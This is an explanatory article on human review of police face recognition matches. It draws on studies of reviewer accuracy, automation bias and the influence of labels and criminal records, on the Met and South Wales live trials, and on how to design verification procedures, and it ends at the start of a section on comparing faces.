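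People can also accept a false match when they meet the person face to face. In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014), passport officers compared photographs with people standing in front of them and accepted 14 per cent of the photographs that showed somebody else. An officer who stops a passer-by after a live alert could make the same mistake when comparing the person with the watchlist photograph. Asking the person questions is likely to help more than looking at their face again.

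Knowing the person helps, but people can still be wrong about a face they know. After a series of bank robberies in the United States in 2014, police arrested Steve Talley, whose estranged ex-wife had identified him in CCTV footage. An FBI facial examiner later supported her identification. Talley was not the robber, but he spent almost two months in maximum-security detention, according to UNSW's *Combining the facial recognition decisions of humans and computers* (2018), an article by the psychologist David White.

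### How a search selects lookalikes

Two people chosen at random from a city are usually easy to tell apart because they differ in age, sex, colouring or face shape. A face recognition search leaves out those easy pairs because it returns the most similar faces. If the culprit is not on the Police National Database, the reviewer sees the closest lookalikes among about 19 million custody photographs.

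If people and software respond to the same features, a face that the software wrongly matches will tend to fool the reviewer too, but the reviewer can catch the mistake if the software misses something that people notice, such as a scar. The Center on Privacy & Technology's *A Forensic Without the Science*, a critical report on American police practice, warns that the software and the person may each compound the other's mistakes.

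*Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015) was the first published test of people on candidate lists from a working system. The test used photographs from Australian passport applications. For each applicant, an earlier version of the Cognitec software that UK police use searched more than a million passport photographs and returned the eight most similar faces. On half the lists, the researchers replaced the lowest-ranked stranger with a photograph from the applicant's previous passport, which for adults was nearly ten years old on average. Participants had to pick out the applicant or say that the applicant was absent.

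The main experiment compared 48 untrained people, 24 passport staff who checked such lists at work, and 7 specialist examiners. Each person judged 180 lists, with 18 seconds per list. The untrained group answered correctly on 47.6 per cent of lists, the passport staff on 48.1 per cent and the examiners on 69.1 per cent. Someone who answered "absent" every time would have scored 50 per cent but missed every true match.

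The examiners did better because they chose the wrong face less often. When the applicant was on the list, they overlooked him or her about as often as everyone else. Avoiding wrong choices is the more useful skill for police work, since a wrong choice can lead officers to an innocent person.

A third of the applicants were children and another third were adolescents or young adults, whose faces change faster, so the scores may understate how well people do with adult suspects. But the effect was modest in a separate experiment without a time limit, where students judged 45 per cent of lists correctly for adults and 39 per cent for children.

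Participants in the Australian tests did slightly better with faces that were not white, getting 52 per cent correct against 48 per cent for white faces. This was unexpected. *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin, 2020) explains that people are usually worse at telling apart faces from racial groups they have seen less of. White and colleagues suggest that the software found closer lookalikes for white applicants because about three-quarters of passport holders are white. They made the comparison by race after the experiment and had not designed the test for it, so it is weak evidence. It still gives police a reason to test whether human review narrows the software's racial disparities, since the result could depend on who is in the database.

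### What specialists can do with more time

Criminal investigators usually have more time to compare faces than operators responding to live alerts. In *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms*, Phillips, Yates and colleagues (2018) gave professionals three months to judge whether each of 20 difficult pairs showed the same person, using their usual tools. Twelve pairs did and eight did not. The participants included examiners who write reports for courts, staff who make quicker comparisons for investigations, and super-recognisers, who have an exceptional natural ability to recognise faces. Students took the test in a single session.

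Participants rated each pair on a seven-point scale from "different" to "same". The researchers scored participants by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that someone rates a randomly chosen true pair as more alike than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect judgement gives 1.

| Group | Participants | Median AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Forensic examiners | 57 | 0.93 |
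| Staff who make quicker comparisons | 30 | 0.87 |
| Super-recognisers | 13 | 0.83 |
| Fingerprint examiners | 53 | 0.76 |
| Students | 31 | 0.68 |

Four algorithms were run on the same test. The oldest, from 2015, scored 0.68, the same as the median student, and the best, from 2017, scored 0.96. Software has improved a great deal since then, so the comparison with people is mainly of historical interest.

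Every specialist group included someone who did worse than the median student, and every group except the students included someone who made no mistakes, so a job title is weak evidence that a particular reviewer is good. Examiners were rarely wrong when they were sure, giving the highest "same person" rating to fewer than 1 per cent of false pairs.

### Practice, training and natural ability

Experience alone doesn't seem to make people better at judging face matches. In 2015, White and colleagues tested passport staff and examiners who had been in their jobs from two months to 26 years, and found no measurable relation between length of service and accuracy. Individual scores ranged from 20 to 85 per cent. Staff checked about 60 candidate lists a day, but presumably seldom learned which of their decisions were wrong.

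Training has a mixed record. Towler, Kemp and colleagues (2019), in *Do professional facial image comparison training courses work?*, reviewed 11 courses for police, passport, border and security staff, all of which taught basic facial anatomy and how to compare faces feature by feature. They then tested 152 novices and 236 practitioners before and after four typical courses. Carragher and colleagues cite this work as evidence that face-matching ability is rather resistant to training. Courses for staff who review matches usually last between an hour and five days, according to *When experience does not promote expertise*, a study of security professionals. Because a certificate from such a course shows only that an officer attended, a force would have to test officers to find out whether they can match faces.

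Natural ability makes a larger difference. Towler, Dunn and colleagues (2023), in *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition*, gave seven super-recognisers a test with pairs of pictures and another with candidate lists like those from the passport office. They scored 97 per cent on the pairs, against 90 per cent for examiners and 82 per cent for students. On the candidate lists, super-recognisers scored only 76 per cent, examiners 69 per cent and students 46 per cent. Super-recognisers did significantly better than students on both tests, but their lead over examiners could be chance.

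Super-recognisers may also sound more certain than equally skilled examiners. Hahn, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Forensic facial examiners versus super-recognizers*, found that examiners used all of a seven-point scale, while super-recognisers' answers clustered towards the confident ends. If a super-recogniser says "definitely him" and an examiner says "probably him", the super-recogniser does not necessarily have better grounds. Within each group, though, more confident people tended to be more accurate.

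### Combining judgements

Averaging several people's ratings is usually more accurate than relying on one person's. In the 2018 test, averaging four examiners' ratings gave a median score of 1, with no errors. Averaging ten students' ratings raised the students' median only from 0.68 to 0.88, still below that of a single examiner. Police who want accurate comparisons would therefore do better to use one good reviewer than to average the ratings of several poor ones.

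These gains depend on people making different mistakes. Howard and colleagues describe earlier research in which pairs did no better than their stronger member, or gained less than they would have if their errors had been independent. A second reviewer is most useful when they judge the pictures before hearing the first reviewer's answer.

The claim that a person and a machine work best together often comes from the same 2018 test. The researchers rescaled the best algorithm's similarity scores, averaged them with one examiner's ratings, and again got a median of 1. This beat the average of two examiners.

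In *Unlocking the power of partnership*, Phillips, Jeckeln and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the 2018 test and an earlier one with 84 face pairs and 73 people. They found that averaging two partners' judgements helps when the partners are about equally accurate. In the 84-pair test, the algorithm alone had an AUC of 0.947. Averaging in a person's judgements could improve the result if that person's own AUC was at least about 0.855, but most people below this level made it worse. Of all the person-algorithm combinations, a quarter did worse than the algorithm alone.

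The researchers got the best results by using only people whose performance was close enough to the machine's and otherwise taking the machine's answer. This raised the average score to 0.969, against 0.962 for combining everyone. They chose the cut-off that worked best on the same data, so a force that applied it to new reviewers should expect a somewhat smaller gain. The study still shows that a reviewer who performs worse than the software can be useful.

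A police reviewer's job differs from the task in these studies, where people and software judged the same mixture of pairs independently and the researchers averaged the results. The reviewer sees only pairs that the software has already scored highly, so selecting them has already used some of the software's information. Barragan and colleagues (2022) argue in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* that the reviewer's main task is to find false positives, while much of the benefit in the older studies may have come from people correcting false negatives. A person can easily see that a face mask or an injury has lowered a true pair's score, but it is harder to see that two very similar faces belong to different people.

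### A test on the software's own mistakes

*Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (Edakoth, Howard and colleagues, 2026) tested people on pairs of strangers whom current commercial software had mistaken for each other. The US Department of Homeland Security paid for the research. Of these studies, it comes closest to measuring how many false matches a reviewer catches, although its participants were untrained.

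The researchers ran good passport-style photographs of about 2,000 volunteers through four commercial algorithms, labelled A to D. For each algorithm, they found the thresholds that gave false match rates of 1 in 1,000, 1 in 10,000, 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million. These four thresholds define three bands of false matches. A pair in the most lenient band counts as a match at the 1 in 1,000 threshold but not at 1 in 10,000. A pair in the strictest band still counts as a match at 1 in 100,000.

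For each algorithm, the researchers picked the three highest-scoring pairs of different people from each score band, leaving out twins. They added the three same-person pairs with the lowest scores above the strictest band, making 12 pairs per algorithm. Each of 801 participants judged one algorithm's 12 pairs on a seven-point scale, in random order and without a time limit. The researchers counted "I am not sure" as a "different people" answer. They did not tell participants what the software had decided, so its answer could not sway them.

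False acceptance rose from 8.5 per cent in the most lenient band to 21 per cent in the strictest. Participants accepted only 67 per cent of the pairs that showed the same person.

Raising the match threshold leaves far fewer false matches, but a reviewer is more likely to accept each one that remains. At a lenient threshold, the false matches include many pairs of faces that look only moderately alike, and a person can reject most of these at a glance. A stricter threshold removes those pairs and leaves the closest lookalikes.

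False acceptance alone does not measure skill, since a reviewer can bring it down to zero by rejecting everything. Edakoth and colleagues therefore also report sensitivity, written *d'* and pronounced "d-prime". Imagine that every pair gives the reviewer some impression of likeness. Impressions of true pairs form one bell curve, impressions of false pairs form another, and the two overlap. *d'* is the distance between the centres of the curves, in standard deviations:

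*d'* = *z*(true acceptance rate) − *z*(false acceptance rate)

The function *z* converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. In the most lenient band, *z*(0.67) is 0.44 and *z*(0.085) is −1.37, so *d'* is 1.81. A *d'* of zero would mean that the reviewer could not tell true pairs from false ones.

| False match rate | False acceptance | *d'* | A reviewer's "yes" multiplies the odds by |
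|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 8.5% | 1.81 | 7.9 |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | about 10% | 1.70 | 6.4 |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million | 21% | 1.24 | 3.2 |

The *d'* values come from the paper. The middle figure for false acceptance is calculated from its statistics, and the last column is true acceptance divided by false acceptance. Most of the decline occurs between the middle band and the strictest one. Pairs in the strictest band were harder than those in the Glasgow Face Matching Test, a standard test on which people score a *d'* of about 1.7.

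The researchers also say that participants applied a looser standard to pairs in the strictest band. This is doubtful, because participants saw pairs from all three bands mixed together and did not know which was which. The calculation uses the same true acceptance rate for every band, so any rise in false acceptance looks like a looser standard. A simpler explanation for the rise is that the faces in the strictest band were more alike.

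The paper's discussion misleadingly says that detection of false positives "dropped by more than half" at the strictest setting. The paper's own figures show that detection fell from 91.5 to 79 per cent, a drop of about a seventh. The share of false matches that people missed, however, more than doubled.

### Some software makes errors that are easier to catch

People caught the errors of some algorithms better than others, although all four algorithms were about equally accurate. In the strictest band, *d'* was 1.44 for algorithm D, 1.31 for A, 1.19 for B and 1.06 for C. The paper's statistics imply that people accepted about 16 or 17 per cent of the false matches from A and D, 24 per cent of those from B and 29 per cent of those from C. Algorithm C's measure of likeness may be closer to people's, so that the pairs it confuses also look the same to a person.

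Edakoth and colleagues conclude that buyers should consider how well people can catch an algorithm's mistakes, as well as how many it makes. This is sensible advice, but the ranking of these four algorithms is uncertain because it rests on three false pairs for each algorithm in the strictest band, and some of those pairs appeared in more than one set. One unusually good pair of lookalikes could account for much of the difference between algorithms. A force would need to test many more pairs before choosing software on this basis.

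### How far the results apply to police reviewers

Some features of the test made it harder than police work. The researchers used the highest-scoring pairs in each band, so people would probably do better on the band as a whole. The true pairs were also difficult, and the study had only six different ones. The participants had no training, whereas UK police use trained operators for retrospective searches. The researchers expect trained examiners to do better, and they cite earlier work in which beginners improved after they were told which facial features to concentrate on.

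Other features made the task easier. The photographs showed faces from the front, in even light and with neutral expressions, unlike stills from a shop camera. Participants compared one pair at a time instead of searching a candidate list. Three-quarters of the pairs were false, which may have encouraged participants to answer "different".

Police may also use stricter software settings than any in the test. About 2,000 people form only about two million pairs, so the researchers could find hardly any errors rarer than one in a million. The live system that Essex Police had tested made roughly one false match in 100 million comparisons. The people it confuses should look more alike than any pair the participants saw, and Edakoth and colleagues expect people to do worse on such pairs.

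A stricter threshold still protects far more people, even though reviewers wrongly accept a larger share of the false matches that it lets through. Suppose that software makes a million comparisons between different people. At a threshold of 1 in 1,000, it reports 1,000 false matches, and reviewers with the error rates in the table would accept about 88 of them. At a threshold of 1 in 100,000, it reports 10, and they would accept about 2, or slightly more if the closest lookalikes are even harder to tell apart.

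Reviewers' error rate can rise when the software improves, so a force that assumes it stays the same can underestimate how many false matches they will accept. If reviewers reject 91.5 per cent of false matches at the old setting, the force would predict that they will accept fewer than one out of 10 at the new setting, when the real number would be two or more.

### What passes through the filter

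Suppose the software reports 1,000 false matches and 1,000 true ones. A reviewer with the error rates from the strictest band would accept 210 of the false matches and miss 330 of the true ones.

The review reduces the share of wrong matches from 50 per cent to 24 per cent. However, the 880 accepted matches that the investigators receive still include about 210 innocent people, whose matches a person has now approved. An investigator who knows only that someone has checked the matches may trust them too much.

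Of the 1,120 rejected matches, 330 are true. The researchers counted "not sure" as a rejection, so some of the 330 are pairs the reviewer was only unsure about. A police force could keep such cases separate and look for other evidence instead of discarding them.

Telling this reviewer to be more careful would reduce one kind of error and increase the other. With a *d'* of 1.24, a reviewer who accepted only 5 per cent of false matches would also reject about two-thirds of the true ones. Accepting 90 per cent of true matches would let through about half of the false ones. To reduce both kinds of error, the force needs a better reviewer, better pictures or evidence other than the face.

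The result also depends on how many of the matches are true before review. In the earlier example, one in ten of the people police search for is in the database. This reviewer's approval would then raise the odds that a match is right from about 4:1 to about 13:1 at a threshold of 0.80, and from 1:3 to roughly even at 0.70. Both are far below the 100:1 odds in the earlier example of an arrest.

When nearly all matches are true, reviewers may also become worse at noticing the false ones. White and colleagues (2015) cite laboratory research on photo-ID checks in which people missed more mismatches when these made up only 10 per cent of the pairs. In the Met's live operations in 2025, about one alert in 180 was wrong.

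## Does seeing the machine's answer change the reviewer's judgement?

Edakoth and colleagues tested people on pairs of faces that the software had got wrong, without showing them the software's decision. But a police reviewer always knows part of that decision, because reviewers see a pair only after the software has rated the two faces as similar.

Knowing the machine's answer can produce automation bias, the tendency to give that answer more weight than it deserves. Some weight is reasonable, because if the software is right 98 times in 100, a reviewer who ignores it will make more mistakes. But when a reviewer relies on the software and an investigator treats the reviewer's agreement as a separate opinion, the investigator counts the software's answer twice.

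Seeing the machine's answer may lead a reviewer to accept a weaker resemblance than they otherwise would. The reviewer may spend less time looking at the faces, or spend that time on the wrong face. Details shown with the match, such as a similarity score or a criminal record, may also change how alike two faces seem.

### How a label lowers the bar

*Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* reports an experiment in which volunteers in Maryland judged 12 pairs of faces on paper, using a seven-point scale from certainly different to certainly the same. The researchers analysed answers from 343 people, after excluding 33 who had got pairs of celebrities wrong. One group saw only the faces. The others also saw a label on each pair, "same person" or "different people", which the researchers attributed to a computer or to another human. Half of these volunteers saw a given pair with one label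 and half saw it with the other, so the labels were wrong half the time and gave no information about the correct answer.

| Label on the pair | False acceptance | True acceptance | Correct overall | A "yes" multiplies the odds by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 70% | 75% | 3.7 |
| "Different people" | 17% | 66% | 75% | 3.9 |
| "Same person" | 25% | 72% | 73% | 2.9 |

Volunteers accepted 25 per cent of the false pairs when the label said "same person", against 17 per cent with the opposite label. They also accepted more of the true pairs, so the overall scores hardly differ and, on their own, would suggest that the labels had no effect. The extra correct acceptances do not reduce the risk to an innocent person in a reference image, who can be harmed only by false acceptances.

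The researchers separated a reviewer's skill, measured by *d'*, from the amount of likeness they require before answering "same". The required likeness is called the criterion:

*c* = −½ × [*z*(true acceptance rate) + *z*(false acceptance rate)]

A criterion of zero means that the reviewer favours neither answer, and a higher value means that they need more resemblance before saying "same". The volunteers' criterion was 0.27 with the label "different people", 0.16 with no label and 0.05 with "same person". Their skill at telling faces apart did not measurably change, but they needed less resemblance to call a pair a match when it was labelled "same person".

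According to the paper, labels shifted judgements around the middle of the seven-point scale by a full step, for example from "not sure" to "somewhat certain" of a match. Across all pairs, ratings moved by an average of 0.39 of a step.

Labels from a human had the same effect as labels from a computer, although distrust of human identification was more common. Of the volunteers asked about other people's ability to identify someone, 18 per cent distrusted it, compared with 8 per cent of those asked about computers. A police sergeant who says "I think that's him" before a colleague has looked could therefore distort the colleague's judgement as much as the software could.

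The volunteers saw both labels, whereas every pair a police reviewer sees is in effect labelled "same person". Tests that hide the software's answer may therefore underestimate how many false matches a reviewer accepts at work. The size of the effect in police work is uncertain, because real software is right far more often than these labels were, and trained staff may be less influenced than volunteers.

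### Do people look less carefully?

Fysh and Bindemann had found a similar effect two years earlier. They labelled pairs of faces with the answers of an imaginary computer, which was right on 60 per cent of pairs, wrong on 20 per cent and undecided on the rest. People did better when the label was right and worse when it was wrong, even though the researchers had told them to ignore the labels, according to *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*. Fysh and Bindemann suggested that the labels drew attention away from the faces.

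If people had looked less carefully, *d'* should have fallen, and the Maryland researchers take its stability as evidence against that explanation. The evidence is fairly good but leaves room for a small effect. With a "same person" label, *d'* was 1.24 instead of 1.39, a difference that could be chance. The volunteers could look for as long as they liked, and nobody timed them. The title of the time-pressure study indicates that people rely more on the machine when they have to hurry, as officers usually do when they review live alerts.

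People also rely more on the software when faces are harder to see. *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* found this with masked faces. Blurred or partly hidden faces on CCTV might have the same effect, although the experiment did not test them.

The clearest evidence about how long reviewers look at each candidate comes from fingerprint searches, which also return a ranked list. In 2012, Dror and colleagues shuffled such lists before giving them to examiners. The examiners spent more time on whichever print was at the top and more often declared it a match, whether or not it was one. Stewart and Kukucka (2025) describe the experiment in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*. Reviewers given a ranked list of faces may likewise start with the top candidate, and perhaps look no further.

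### Scores and criminal records

Stewart and Kukucka tested whether such details sway people who review face searches. They gave two mock searches each to 156 Americans recruited online, and analysed the answers of the 149 who did not guess the study's purpose. Each search showed a real surveillance image of a robber and three similar-looking men supposedly returned by the software. The researchers had found these men's photographs on the internet, and presumably none of them was the robber. Participants rated how much each man looked like the robber from 1 to 7, then picked the robber or answered "none of them".

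In one search, each man had a "biometric confidence score" of 98, 90 or 84, assigned at random. The average likeness rating was 4.2 for the man with a score of 98, 3.6 for the man with 90 and 3.2 for the man with 84. But the scores did not affect whom people picked. Of the 110 participants who chose somebody, 38 picked the man with the highest score, 35 the man with the middle score and 37 the man with the lowest.

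In the other search, the men were randomly assigned biographies. One had convictions for similar crimes, one had been in prison when the robbery took place, and one had served in the US Coast Guard. The biographies had little effect on the likeness ratings but a large effect on whom people chose. Of the 84 people who picked someone, 43 chose the man with the convictions and 19 chose the man who had served in the Coast Guard.

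The remaining 22 chose the man who had been in prison at the time of the robbery. The researchers suspect that many participants noticed the word "incarcerated" and missed the date. This is plausible, since most of them did badly on a later test of what they had read. A busy officer could make the same mistake with a custody record and treat an alibi as a reason for suspicion.

It is too early to conclude that a criminal record sways people more than a score. The search with scores showed only white men and the search with biographies showed only Black men, while about seven in ten participants were white. People find faces from other racial groups harder to tell apart, and may rely more on other clues when a comparison is hard. Each search also used only one set of faces.

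Most participants also picked someone even though the robber was never among the candidates, an error that has less to do with bias. The share was 74 per cent in the search with scores and 57 per cent in the other. Real searches return closer lookalikes than three photographs found on the internet, and often return many more of them.

Professional experience may not stop irrelevant details from influencing reviewers. Stewart and Kukucka cite an experiment in which fingerprint examiners changed 17 per cent of their own earlier judgements after hearing that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi. In another, misleading information affected experienced crime scene investigators as much as students. Neither group was comparing faces, so police reviewers might do better, but there is no obvious reason to expect it.

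A suspect's record can be relevant to an investigation, but it gives no information about what the suspect looks like. If knowing the record makes two faces look more alike to a reviewer, it has already influenced the reviewer's judgement of the match. An investigator who then cites the record as further support for the match counts it twice.

### Following wrong answers and overruling right ones

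Carragher and Hancock (2022), in *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks*, found that people score worse than accurate software even when they can see its answers. If they simply deferred to the software, they would score about as well as it does.

In five experiments, members of the British public judged 84 pairs of faces without help, then another 84 with some participants seeing "Computer says: same" or "Computer says: different" under each pair. Half of the pairs showed the same person twice and half showed two different people. The researchers told participants who saw the labels to correct the computer when they thought it was wrong. A real algorithm had classified all 168 pairs correctly, so the researchers inserted mistakes, mostly on the pairs it had classified by the narrowest margins.

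| Version of the test | Computer alone | People alone | People with the computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very accurate computer | 97.6% | 75.5% | 83.5% |
| Same, with a similarity score added | 97.6% | 76.2% | 86.6% |
| Accurate computer, accuracy disclosed | 92.9% | 76.6% | 84.0% |
| Same, accuracy not disclosed | 92.9% | 74.3% | 81.2% |
| Poor computer, accuracy disclosed | 54.8% | 73.9% | 73.6% |
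| Same, accuracy not disclosed | 54.8% | 76.0% | 75.0% |
| Mistakes only on pairs that people find easy | 90.5% | 75.3% | 82.9% |
| Mistakes only on pairs that people find hard | 90.5% | 76.5% | 83.1% |

For each accurate computer, people who saw its answers did better than they had alone but worse than the computer did. Adding a score or disclosing the computer's accuracy made no significant difference.

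In the first version, someone who copied all the computer's answers would have got 82 of the 84 pairs right. The average participant got about 70. At most two of their roughly 14 mistakes could have come from copying the computer's errors, so they must have overruled about 12 correct answers. They also failed to correct some of its errors. When the computer labelled two strangers as the same person, participants were about 15 percentage points less accurate than people judging alone. That figure comes from only two pairs, but accuracy also fell in the larger test, where the computer's mistakes were on pairs that about 90% of people or more had judged correctly without help.

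Reviewers follow the computer when they are unsure and overrule it when they feel sure, but how sure they feel is not a reliable sign of whether the computer is right about a particular pair. This habit can therefore cause both kinds of error. On hard pairs, reviewers tend to accept the computer's answer even when it is wrong, and occasionally a strong but mistaken impression leads them to reject a correct one.

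When a computer is right far more often than it is wrong, even a modest tendency to overrule it can introduce more errors than it corrects. If the computer gets 82 answers right and 2 wrong, a reviewer improves the total only by being more than 41 times as likely to overrule a wrong answer as a right one. If it gets 76 of 84 right, the reviewer must be more than 9.5 times as likely. A reviewer who overruled half of that second computer's 8 mistakes and a tenth of its 76 correct answers would correct 4 errors and introduce between 7 and 8. A supervisor who counted only how often the reviewer disagreed with the machine would still consider them appropriately sceptical.

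The results with the poor computer are more encouraging, because its answers did not make people less accurate, even when the researchers had told them only that it would be right on "most" pairs. Carragher and Hancock suggest that people can roughly gauge how reliable a system is as they use it. However, it is easier to notice that a system is often wrong than to catch a rare error.

Overall accuracy counts rejecting a true match and accepting a false one as equal errors, but police may weigh them differently. A force may be willing to lose several correct leads to avoid one wrongful arrest, so a reviewer who scores worse than the software could still be worth having. These experiments also used paid volunteers and clear photographs. Their most useful result for police is that adding a reviewer does not automatically combine the strengths of the person and the software.

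### What officers did in London in 2018 and 2019

Unlike laboratory volunteers, the officers described in *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial* (Fussey and Murray, 2019) judged matches while suspects were walking away. Fussey watched the Met's last six trials of live face recognition, held between June 2018 and February 2019, mostly from the control room where officers reviewed the alerts.

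The system produced 46 alerts, of which 42 were suitable for analysis. Officers rejected 16 of these and decided to go after the person in the other 26, but lost four of them in the crowd. Identity checks on the 22 people they stopped showed that the system had matched eight correctly and 14 wrongly. The watchlist was out of date for some of the eight, and at least one was no longer wanted at all.

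The researchers found that eight of 42 alerts were verifiably correct. Nobody checked the identities of the 16 people whose alerts officers rejected or of the four who disappeared, so the true share of wrong alerts lay between a third and four-fifths. Newspapers and campaigners often reported the top of that range, 81 per cent, as the error rate. Thompson (2019), in *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases*, writes that four out of five people identified as possible suspects were innocent. The Met publicly attacked the findings, although it had declined the researchers' offer of a right of reply.

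The 22 stops matter most for judging the human check. Officers were supposed to act if a match was more likely right than wrong, but only 36 per cent of the people they stopped had been correctly matched. Even if all four people lost in the crowd were correct matches, the share would be 46 per cent.

If all 16 alerts that officers rejected were wrong, there were at least 30 wrong alerts, and officers acted on 14 of them, or 47 per cent. If any of the rejected alerts were right, the share was higher. In Edakoth and colleagues' test, untrained people accepted 21 per cent of the hardest false pairs, but they had good photographs, no deadline and no knowledge of the software's result. The London sample is also small.

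Fussey and Murray describe a "presumption to intervene" among officers. Until midway through the third trial, officers accepted every alert they were able to act on, seven in all, and six of those were wrong. The presumption did not come from their instructions, because briefings before each trial told them that a match did not establish anyone's identity.

Some of the pressure came from how the work was organised. Officers in the control room sometimes radioed a description of the person to colleagues on the street while they were still comparing the faces. Each time, somebody tried to stop the person. Placing the street team near the cameras made people easier to catch but left less time to compare the pictures. During the last trial, in Romford, officers on the street received alerts on handheld devices and could make their own decisions. They never rejected a control room decision to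 stop someone but frequently overruled a decision to let someone go, so their review only added stops.

In Soho on 18 December 2018, one officer left the control van at once to intercept a man, while the others kept looking at the pictures and began to think that the ages did not fit. By the time they reached this view, their colleague had stopped the man and confirmed that he was wanted. Acting quickly happened to produce the right result, since more deliberation would have led them to reject a true match. The officers in the van had the same images and disagreed, so the outcome of a human check may depend on which officer acts first.

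Stopping someone on a doubtful match is easier to defend if the stop is short and polite. At one of the Romford trials, however, people refused to let officers scan their fingerprints in the street, and officers could then arrest them and take them to a police station to identify them.

In South Wales, which ran the other large British trial, operators were much more willing to reject alerts. Route Fifty's *How facial recognition technology aids police* (2018) reports that operators judged only 3 per cent of the suggested matches to be accurate at the trial's first deployment, for the Champions League. By March 2018 the figure was around 46 per cent. These percentages are based on operators' opinions, not confirmed identities, so we cannot tell from them how many of the rejections were correct. But operators clearly weren't accepting matches automatically at the first deployment, where they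 rejected 97 per cent of them.

Fussey, Davies and Innes (2021) draw on both trials in *'Assisted' Facial Recognition and the Reinvention of Suspicion and Discretion* to argue that officers' discretion shapes what the technology can do and is shaped by it in turn. In one of their examples, summarised by Computer Weekly, an officer who recognises somebody in the street may have grounds to stop and search them, but with live face recognition the software makes the initial recognition. The officer starts with the software's suspicion and must find a reason to drop it, which may help to explain why so many of the Met's officers went ahead.

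### When nearly every alert is right

These rates are out of date, because the software and the thresholds have both changed since the Met's trials, which used a threshold of 0.55. Officers stopped 14 people because of wrong alerts in six trials, whereas the force recorded only 12 wrong alerts, out of about 2,100, in all of 2025. An officer who accepted every alert today would stop far fewer of the wrong people than the more sceptical officers did in 2018, so defenders of the current system are right that the old figures should not be used against it.

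Their argument is weaker if they also cite the old rejections as proof that officers catch errors. Two of the alerts officers rejected in Soho had matched someone to a person of the other sex, which is an easy mistake to spot. Better software makes fewer such mistakes, and its remaining errors are harder for a person to see.

False matches may be harder to catch because they are rare. Suppose that one alert in 180 is wrong, as at the Met in 2025, and that a reviewer accepts 67 per cent of true matches and 21 per cent of false ones, like the volunteers on the hardest pairs in Edakoth and colleagues' test. Out of 180 alerts, this reviewer would reject 59 correct ones and have about a four in five chance of catching the wrong one. No force would put up with that for long, so officers would learn to accept almost every alert unless the mismatch was obvious, and they would usually be right to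 do so.

Officers would also get little practice at spotting wrong matches. An officer who reviews 100 alerts a year would see one about every 21 months. Nearly every person they approached would be the one on the list, and each correct match would give them a reason to check the next alert less closely.

For face matching, this is still partly a prediction. *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches* (2024) comes closer to police conditions than the older photo-ID research on rare mismatches. Participants saw the answers of a real, highly accurate system, and only 10 per cent of the pairs showed different people. Those who saw only the system's verdict were more inclined to answer "match" than those who also saw its similarity score, and were overconfident on difficult pairs, but the two groups were equally accurate. The system made no mistakes, so the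 test could not measure how often people would have caught one. The 10 per cent share of mismatches is also about 18 times the Met's share of wrong alerts.

The Met's six mistaken stops in the year to September 2025 are consistent with the prediction but do not prove it, because close resemblance or a willingness to stop people on weak evidence could explain them equally well.

In a retrospective search, by contrast, the reviewer gets plenty of practice at rejecting candidates. If the software returns 20, at least 19 are normally wrong, however good the software is. But after rejecting 19 faces, the reviewer may accept the twentieth because it is the closest match on the list, even though the person in the probe image may not be on the list at all.

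## How should a verification procedure be designed?

A reviewer who has rejected 19 of the 20 faces on a candidate list needs to feel free to reject the last one too. That depends partly on choices made before the review, such as whether the picture was good enough to search with and how many candidates the software should return. Police bodies have written procedures for most of these choices. Researchers have tested some of the steps separately, but the full procedures are based mainly on the experience of the people who use them.

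### Before the search

The Metropolitan Police's *MPS RFR Policy Document* normally allows a retrospective search only if less intrusive methods, such as asking colleagues or following up an address, have failed or would not work. This protects privacy. It can also make a later comparison of faces more informative, because a resemblance is stronger evidence if police found the suspect through an address than if software selected him for that resemblance.

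Somebody then has to decide whether the probe image is usable. The Major Cities Chiefs Association, which represents police chiefs in large American cities, recommended in 2021 that a trained person decide this before running the search. Many systems return candidates even for a very poor picture, and some candidates can look very similar to a blurred face because the blur hides the differences. A reviewer who has already seen a good lookalike may be reluctant to judge the picture unusable. If the sergeant in Robert Dillon's case had been required first to list the features he could see clearly, the list might have been too short to justify a search.

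The association does not think this decision requires a number. A force could still set one, such as a minimum number of pixels between the eyes, by running its software on deliberately degraded pictures of known people. The National Physical Laboratory's test of the police database algorithm used faces with about 200 pixels between the eyes, so it does not show how far below that a force can safely go.

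Anyone who edits the picture should keep the original and record each change. Cropping doesn't alter the face, but software that sharpens a blurred face or fills in a hidden eye can add detail that the camera never recorded. The edited face may then not match any real person, so the reviewer should compare the candidates with the original. Algorithms differ in how they turn a face into a template, so each force would have to measure how much a given edit raises the risk of a false match.

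The threshold determines how many true matches a force will give up to avoid false ones. The length of the candidate list also matters, because every extra candidate gives the reviewer another chance to make a mistake. Suppose the person in the probe image is not in the database and a reviewer wrongly accepts one stranger in 20. With five candidates, the reviewer has a 23 per cent chance of accepting at least one of them. With 20 candidates, the chance is 64 per cent.

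The Major Cities Chiefs Association advises agencies to ask for as many candidates as an examiner has time to compare, which is probably bad advice when the picture is good. In the laboratory's test, the right photograph came first in all but three of 3,513 searches, so 19 further candidates could have added at most three correct matches. A longer list is easier to justify when the picture is poor, because the right face may come lower down. In both cases, a force should set a threshold as well as a limit on length, so that the software can return an empty list.

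Filters can shorten the list of candidates, for example by excluding people over 60. The association warns that recorded ages may be wrong and advises filtering only by what is visible in the picture. A mistaken filter is especially harmful because it removes the right person and leaves the reviewer with only wrong candidates.

### Comparing the faces

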